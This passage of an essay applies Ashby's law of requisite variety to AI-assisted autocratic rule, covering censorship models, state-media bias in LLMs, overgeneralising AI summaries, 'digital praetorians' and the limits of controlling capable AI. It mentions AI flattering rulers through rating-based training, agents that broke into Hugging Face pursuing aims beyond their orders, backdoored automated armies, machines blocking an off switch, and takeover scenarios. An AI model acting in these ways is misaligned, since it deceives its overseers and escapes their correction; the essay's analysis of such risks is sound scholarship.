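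This is because people who censor themselves leave the model few examples to learn from. Suppose one post in a thousand would complain about corruption if people felt free to, but fear cuts this to one in a million. A collection of 10 million posts would then contain 10 complaints instead of 10,000, and doubling the collection would add only another 10. Yang found that adding more censored posts hardly improved the model, while adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter improved it considerably, so speech from open societies helps to train the censorship systems of closed ones.

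How much foreign data helps is uncertain. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, thinks it can't make up for what is missing, because people in China use homophones and coded jokes that rarely appear on Western sites. He advises Chinese critics who write abroad to use plain language, so that the censors don't learn the codes. His view and Yang's results are compatible if foreign data narrows the gap without closing it. Law also says platforms still need human censors for ambiguous cases.

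Yang measured how well AI censors, not how well it informs a ruler, and a system can be good at one without being good at the other. Law describes a WeChat user who joked to a colleague about Xi Jinping's interest in living to 150. The message disappeared from the user's phone, and the colleague never received it. A system that can delete such jokes can also count them, and a ruler might learn more from that count than from a poll. But once people learn that the system reads their messages, they stop joking, and the count is no longer useful. The count would also miss jokes that the software doesn't recognise as political.

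A reader who replied to Farrell's post doubted that any of this threatens China's government. The reader argued that it has held power since 1949 with the help of local officials and informants, and doesn't need especially good data on what people think. This objection is reasonable for a ruler who has a loyal army and party and only wants to stay in office, but weaker for one who wants the economy to work and so also needs to hear about bad bridges, unpaid wages and empty shops.

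The same problem affects AI that writes reports. Six studies in *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that government control of the media already shapes what AI models write, because state media are part of the text they learn from. The researchers asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English, and the Chinese answers were more positive about China's leaders and institutions. An official in Beijing who asks a model in Chinese how people regard the government may therefore get an answer based partly on the government's own media.

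The team ran these tests in 2023 and 2024. A later check suggests that newer models still have the problem. Given half of a phrase from state media, they supplied the other half substantially more often than the older models did. That may be partly because newer models memorise text better in general.

### Do AI summaries keep the details?

A ruler may have honest reports and only want AI to shorten them. The closest evidence on how AI does this comes from summaries of scientific research. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) had ten AI models summarise 200 research abstracts, and had some of the models also summarise 100 full medical articles. They checked whether each of the 4,900 summaries claimed more than the original.

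They counted a conclusion as broad if it made a claim about a whole group without saying how many, described a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action. Suppose an official reports that 62% of 400 farmers in two districts accepted a new tax in March. "Farmers accept the new tax" leaves out the number, the place and the date. "The government should extend the tax" also turns a finding into advice. A ruler who reads either sentence may not send inspectors to the other provinces.

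Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of those abstracts did, first when the researchers just asked for a summary and then when they also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 89 | 93 |

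Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse, and it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across the models the researchers tested this way. They don't know why, but suggest that telling a model to avoid mistakes may make mistakes more likely, as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. A ruler therefore can't assume that an order to be accurate will work. Setting the models to write with as little randomness as possible cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

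People who know the subject do much better than this. Experts' summaries of the full medical articles broadened the conclusions no more than could be due to chance. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high for the four AI systems compared with them. But the experts were writing for other doctors. Peters and Chin-Yee expect university press offices, which want attention, to exaggerate more, and a ruler's officials may be more like a press office than like these experts.

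The figures also include some harmless changes. "Surgery was associated with less cancer" and "surgery is associated with less cancer" will mean the same to many readers. Grawitch similarly argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that what counts as a mistake depends on what the summary is for. But readers can easily misunderstand unqualified statements. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) found in *Generics in science communication* that lay people, scientists and AI models interpret them differently. If a machine writes "miners are angry" because some miners are, the ruler may think most are.

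Newer models were mostly worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the oldest, didn't differ significantly from the original abstracts, while ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 were far more likely to broaden them. ChatGPT-4.5 did better than those two, and no version of Claude differed significantly from the originals. The researchers collected their last summaries in March 2025, and many models have come out since, so the exact figures are out of date. But models of the same age differed greatly, so a ruler has reason to test a model before relying on it.

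### Flattery and sameness

A minister may flatter a ruler out of fear, but an AI system could end up doing it because the ruler enjoys it. Developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest this could explain some of the overstatement, since raters may prefer a confident answer to a hedged one.

If the ruler's ratings train the system, a mild preference for good news could have the same effect as a ban on bad news. Suppose the ruler compares pairs of summaries of the same reports and, six times out of ten, prefers the one that leaves out a failing harvest. A system trained only to get the better rating would learn to leave out the harvest every time. The ruler could reduce the problem by rating summaries months later, when it is clear which gave a useful warning.

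Rulers have long protected themselves against flattery by using several informants. Weber, drawing on the political scientist Minxin Pei, says that China's Communist Party keeps rival security agencies partly to avoid relying on a single source. If five agencies each miss one plot in five and their mistakes are independent, all five will miss the same plot only once in 3,125 cases. But copies of one model can fail together, as in the case of the widows' pensions. If all five agencies use the same model to sort their reports, they may all miss the same plot one time in five. The ruler will also be more confident than before, because five agencies agree that nothing is wrong.

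Buying models from five companies would help, but perhaps less than it seems. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023) argues that censorship and propaganda make a country's data more uniform, and that this can also affect AI developed in democracies. Five models that learned about a province from the same state newspaper may well make the same mistake about it.

### Looking things up

A good argument for AI is that it can let a ruler recover what a summary leaves out. Finding the original report behind one line of a summary used to mean sending somebody to an archive, if the archive still had it. An AI system can keep every report and find any of them in seconds. At 10 bits a second, a ruler can specify one record among 50 million in under three seconds. Weber describes police using AI to search hundreds of thousands of cameras for a person in a green hoodie, or for a particular car that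 behaved unusually in the past week.

AI can also read every petition in full, even the last of 50,000, which a tired clerk would skim. It can point out the one village where the price of bread rose on a day when the national average fell. Such software could reveal much of what a national average hides, without the overload that Beer warned of when computers printed longer reports.

But a search finds only what the ruler thinks to look for. A ruler who reads that there were twelve natural disasters can ask how many were epidemics, but will ask only if they suspect that the category includes problems that need different responses. In 2022, a search for banned slogans would have missed protesters holding blank paper.

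Software that flags exceptions partly solves this, since it can report things nobody asked about, but it still needs a definition of normal. If officials in every province inflate their harvest figures a little more each year, no province stands out from the others and no year differs much from the one before, so the software reports nothing. The ruler then finds out through a bread shortage, an example of regulation by error.

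The ruler could instead ask the system which questions to ask. That may often work well, because a model that has processed all the reports can find connections the ruler would miss. But the system would then select which differences reach the ruler, and it would select well only if it had honest reports and accurate information about the ruler's aims.

A quicker check is to read a random sample of the original reports. Reading 50 petitions at three minutes each takes two and a half hours. If one petition in twenty is about something the summaries leave out, the ruler has a 92% chance of seeing at least one. If only one in a thousand is, the chance is about 5%, so the ruler will miss most rare omissions this way. The ruler also won't learn anything that people are too frightened to put in a petition.

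## Does the law show that a ruler will still need other people?

AI could take over much of a state's routine work, although it could also leave the ruler badly informed. Someone who doubts that one person could ever govern without other people might look for a proof in Ashby's law:

1. A state presents more variety than one person can meet.
2. A regulator needs requisite variety to keep outcomes acceptable.
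3. So most of the variety that regulates a state must come from something other than the ruler.
4. Only people can supply it, or only people can be trusted to.
5. So the ruler depends on other people.

The law supports the first three steps, with some qualifications. It doesn't support the fourth, so the conclusion needs some other argument.

### How much help does the law require?

Whether a state presents more variety than one person can meet depends on what the ruler wants and how often things go wrong. A ruler who wants a working economy almost certainly has too little variety, but one who only wants to stay in office may have enough, at least when little is going wrong.

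Buffering and low standards also reduce the help that a ruler needs. Suppose a state faces 4,096 kinds of trouble, and the ruler accepts any of four outcomes. Granaries, dykes and savings give the troubles in each group of 16 the same effect. The state then needs at least 4,096 ÷ (16 × 4) = 64 responses, or 6 bits. If the ruler can choose among only eight, or 3 bits, helpers have to supply the other 3 bits. If the buffering covered groups of 128, the ruler's eight responses would be enough and the law would not require any helpers. Few states have that much buffering, so most of the variety in responses probably has to come from sources other than the ruler.

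### Must the help come from people?

Ashby's regulator is whatever picks a column in the table, and his examples include thermostats as well as generals. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) applies the same theorem to AI agents. It adds that a regulator will fail if it can't obtain and pass on corrective signals fast enough, even with a good rule and strong responses. This applies to ministries and computers alike. A clerk and a program that send the same grain to the same villages on the same days contribute the same variety.

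The claim that only people can supply the variety therefore depends on what machines can do now, and it gets weaker as they improve. Some governments already plan to replace many officials. The blog post *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* reports that in 2025 Russia's digital development minister said AI could replace half of the country's officials, or slightly more. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of the federal government's operations within two years. These ambitions don't show that machines can do the work.

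Dictators have rarely trusted their subordinates. This weakens another argument the sceptic could make, that only people can be trusted with the work of governing. The general who is best at winning wars is also best placed to lead a coup, so dictators often choose loyal people over capable ones and get a badly governed state. The blog post draws on a Foreign Affairs article by its author and the security expert Bruce Schneier. They argue that AI gives dictators two ways to deal with this problem, by watching their subordinates more closely and by replacing them.

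Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian state network RT, has said that some of its news anchors don't exist, and that they need no salary and won't get arrested. They also can't protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova did soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when she ran onto a live Russian news broadcast with an anti-war sign.

China's Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. The software had enough variety to find corrupt officials, but the governments still needed those officials' cooperation.

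*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. A state can't jail an AI agent as it can a disloyal official, and the agent has no feelings that would make it fear punishment. The paper concludes that "machine loyalty" is not loyalty in human terms.

This matters less if a machine follows orders without needing a threat. A ruler may not care whether an agent is loyal in the human sense, as long as it collects the taxes. Retraining a model can also change every copy at once, which no ruler can do with generals. The danger comes when a machine pursues something other than its orders, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did, and the ruler has neither an effective threat nor a reliable way to retrain it. So whether a ruler can trust a machine depends on the machine's aims and on how well the ruler can detect and change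 them. The machine's variety alone doesn't determine this.

### Does enough AI make people dispensable?

The opposite argument starts from the same law and concludes that a ruler with enough AI no longer needs anyone else, because the AI can supply the variety the ruler needs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a more careful version of this claim. Even dictators currently rely on a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, but the paper argues that this would end if AI that obeyed the dictator could perform the state's key functions. For more on the risk, it cites Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's work on whether a small group could use AI to seize power.

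Supporters' influence over a ruler doesn't depend on how many responses they have. A soldier who might refuse to fire on a crowd has influence even if firing is a very simple task. An obedient machine that could replace the soldier would remove that influence. This is a good reason to worry about automated armies, but only if the machines are obedient as well as capable.

Ashby's law can't show that a ruler will still need other people, because requisite variety is necessary for control but not sufficient. If there are eight kinds of trouble, each with a different right response, a machine that can make all eight responses has requisite variety. But there are 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, ways to assign a response to each trouble, and only one is always right. Picking it takes 24 bits of information.

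A ruler who had the right answers could supply 24 bits in a few seconds. Choosing one of 1,024 responses for each of a million kinds of trouble would take 10 million bits, or about 28 ten-hour days at 10 bits a second. As in the earlier 20-bit example, any part of the selection the ruler didn't supply would have to come from the machine's makers, its training or chance.

The plan also has to change when the country does. A second machine could correct the first, but then something has to correct the second. Telukunta and colleagues point out that who governs the governor is a long-standing problem in cybernetics. However many machines the ruler adds, either the ruler or other people must correct the last one, or it goes uncorrected.

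The sceptic's argument still fails, because one person might be able to correct the last machine without help if the signs of failure are few and clear. The law is consistent with a ruler who needs no human helpers, but it doesn't show that such a ruler is possible.

AI could also add to the disturbances. *Algorithmic A-Legality* argues that productivity gains will reduce the value of human labour and leave authoritarian states with more unemployed and dissatisfied citizens. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that automated armies could make coups more likely, because someone could take them over through a cyberattack, a hidden backdoor or an insider's instructions. A plotter might then need the help of only one engineer instead of several regiments.

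Some people think a very small group could still succeed. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous blogger nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. The estimate combines gut feelings with a simple model, and it assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Ashby's law can't establish the second assumption, which the reverse argument also needs.

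Most of the risk in this estimate involves a head of government. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, mainly because its government could see the company becoming too powerful and stop it. On this view, a small group's main obstacle may be a rival with the power to intervene, even if the group's AI has all the variety it needs.

### Can people control a machine more capable than themselves?

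Some people use the law to argue that humans can't control AI systems more capable than themselves. They treat the human as the regulator and the AI's behaviour as the disturbance. If an AI can do 1,024 different things and its owner has 16 responses, at least 64 outcomes remain possible.

Critics object that the law does not address capability. A strong chess program can play far more games than its owner could follow, but if the owner only wants it to beat ordinary players, it will win almost all its games against them. A weaker program's results would vary more. A more capable system can therefore be easier to regulate, as long as it is capable of what its owner wants.

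The calculation also assumes that one response never gives the same outcome against two behaviours. An off switch breaks this assumption, because pressing it stops the machine whatever it was doing, so a single response can deal with all 1,024 behaviours. But this works only if the owner notices the problem in time, the machine doesn't prevent the owner from pressing the switch, and the owner can manage without the machine. A ruler whose pensions, police and power stations all run on the same machine may not be able to manage without it.

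*A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (2026) argues that a check on AI has to distinguish the kinds of behaviour the system actually shows, and that their number is limited. It also considers research in which weak supervisors get good results from stronger AI models, which seems to contradict Ashby's law. It argues that the supervisors are teaching the stronger model, not guarding it. They give it a direction to improve in, but they don't cover everything it might do. If that is right, a ruler might be able to train an AI but not to guard it.

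Even an AI that follows every order might have a large effect on which orders the ruler gives. Some people who apply the law to AI worry about whether humans can keep their judgement steady when surrounded by persuasive machines.

### A ruler in name only

A ruler could thus keep the title while an AI system, or the people who build and maintain it, makes the choices. *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, which defines control as setting achievable goals and reliably reaching them, separates the entity that sets a goal from the system that achieves it. It gives four conditions for control. A ruler with very capable AI could fail to meet any of them:

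| Condition | How the ruler could fail to meet it |
|---|---|
| Setting goals and changing them when necessary | The ruler adopts whatever aims the AI recommends |
| A working loop of sensing, deciding and acting | Engineers alter what the sensors report |
| Requisite variety | A new kind of trouble needs a response that the AI doesn't have |
| Subsystems whose goals fit the ruler's | The police's AI serves the chief of police |

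Ashby's law covers only one of these conditions. The paper's definition also excludes goals that would be achieved without any action, so wanting the sun to rise doesn't count as controlling the sunrise. By the same reasoning, a ruler who only orders what the machine would have done anyway controls very little, even if the country always does what the ruler ordered.

A ruler can also set a goal and not get it. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* describes regulation by error with a formula that amounts to:

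correction = K × (target − reading)

Suppose the ruler sets a target of 100 coins for a sack of flour, and an engineer changes the sensors so that every reading is 10 coins too low. The regulator corrects the price until the ruler's screen shows 100, but the real price is then 110. The engineer has chosen the real price, even though the regulator has all the variety it needs and has worked perfectly.

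Schneier and his co-author argue that AI systems need a small staff to build, maintain and retrain them, whose work is too technical for the ruler to judge. They call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guard that protected Roman emperors and later sold the throne to the highest bidder. The staff can decide which threats the system flags and what reaches the ruler. During Yevgeny Prigozhin's march on Moscow in 2023, Putin depended on his security services to tell him what was happening. In a similar crisis, a future ruler might depend on software, and engineers who had made a deal with the challenger could delay its warnings by a few hours.

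The ruler could test the system by changing a goal and sending somebody to check whether the country follows. That would expose the engineer who changed the price of flour, but not engineers who do everything the ruler asks until a coup begins.

Their article assumes that these engineers come from the regime's own people. In the blog post, Schneier's co-author adds that most autocracies can't build the most advanced AI themselves, so their praetorians may be foreign companies. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the data centre that the United Arab Emirates is building with OpenAI in Abu Dhabi. In June 2026 an American export-control order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut both models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

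Byzantine emperors employed the Varangians as guards because foreigners had no local supporters or relatives in rival factions. But the Varangians stayed loyal because nobody else protected them, whereas an American company that rents AI to a ruler answers to the American government. Renting AI may therefore make a palace coup less likely while giving another state more influence over the ruler.

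Schneier's co-author concludes that the ruler's dependence on people shifts to engineers at home or companies abroad. This is persuasive as long as AI needs human maintenance, which the co-author expects to continue for the foreseeable future. But the co-author also mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that AI systems would soon be fully autonomous. If so, the engineers could lose their power over the ruler, and the ruler would depend on the AI's own aims. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* allows an AI to count as an entity that sets goals if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, whether or not it is conscious.

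Being a ruler in name only is a matter of degree. The same paper argues that nobody has absolute control, and that an entity can control one goal but not another. A ruler might decide exactly whom the police arrest and have no influence over the price of food. Every ruler delegates, so delegation alone doesn't make a ruler powerless. A ruler's power depends on which goals the ruler can still change and achieve.

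### What would people still do?

Even if the law doesn't require human helpers, a ruler may have other reasons to keep some, such as checking the machines. According to the *Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework*, a check needs speed, independence and the ability to tell different behaviours apart. Only the last is a matter of variety, and software may be better at it than people. Telukunta and colleagues cite an argument that occasional audits are not enough for agents that choose how to do a task, which also favours software that monitors them constantly.

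Human inspectors might be more useful for their independence, since they are less likely than another copy of a model to repeat its mistakes. But the *Framework* argues that independence must rest on institutions, not professional ethics. Even an honest inspector may overlook things if the engineers set their pay. A ruler can protect inspectors from the engineers, but inspectors whom the ruler can dismiss at will have a reason to report whatever the ruler wants to hear. The *Framework* also argues that rebuilding a check takes far more resources than maintaining one, so a ruler who dismissed the inspectors while everything was working might not be able to replace them in time.

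A ruler could also keep people in government to take responsibility. Telukunta and colleagues report a proposal that machines should absorb the variety while people set the limits and answer for the consequences. A minister who answers for a failed pension system may add no variety to it, but the minister's resignation may calm the public more than a software update would.

Variety is a better reason to keep people who repair things. After IT specialists began to leave Russia in 2022, the government gave tech workers deferments from conscription, subsidised their mortgages and exempted their firms from taxes. An AI system may need only a few engineers, but a government can't know in advance which ones and can't train replacements quickly, so it tries to keep them all. In Ashby's terms, it keeps a stock of responses to faults that haven't happened yet. AI may reduce this need, since agents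 already repair software, but they can't yet replace a burnt-out transformer without human help. One reader of the blog post also warned that an enemy could destroy the data centres that such a state relies on. The ruler would then need officials who still knew how to run the country without them.

Telling the ruler unwelcome truths takes almost no variety. "The regiment won't fire on the crowd" is one bit, and any ruler can take that in. A machine might deliver the message better than an official, since it has no career to protect, unless it was trained to please the ruler or its engineers have filtered the reports. But it can only pass on what it can find out. A sergeant may know from conversations in the barracks that the regiment won't fire, although nobody has written it down or said it near a microphone. Whether the sergeant tells anybody probably depends on how the last person who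 brought bad news was treated.
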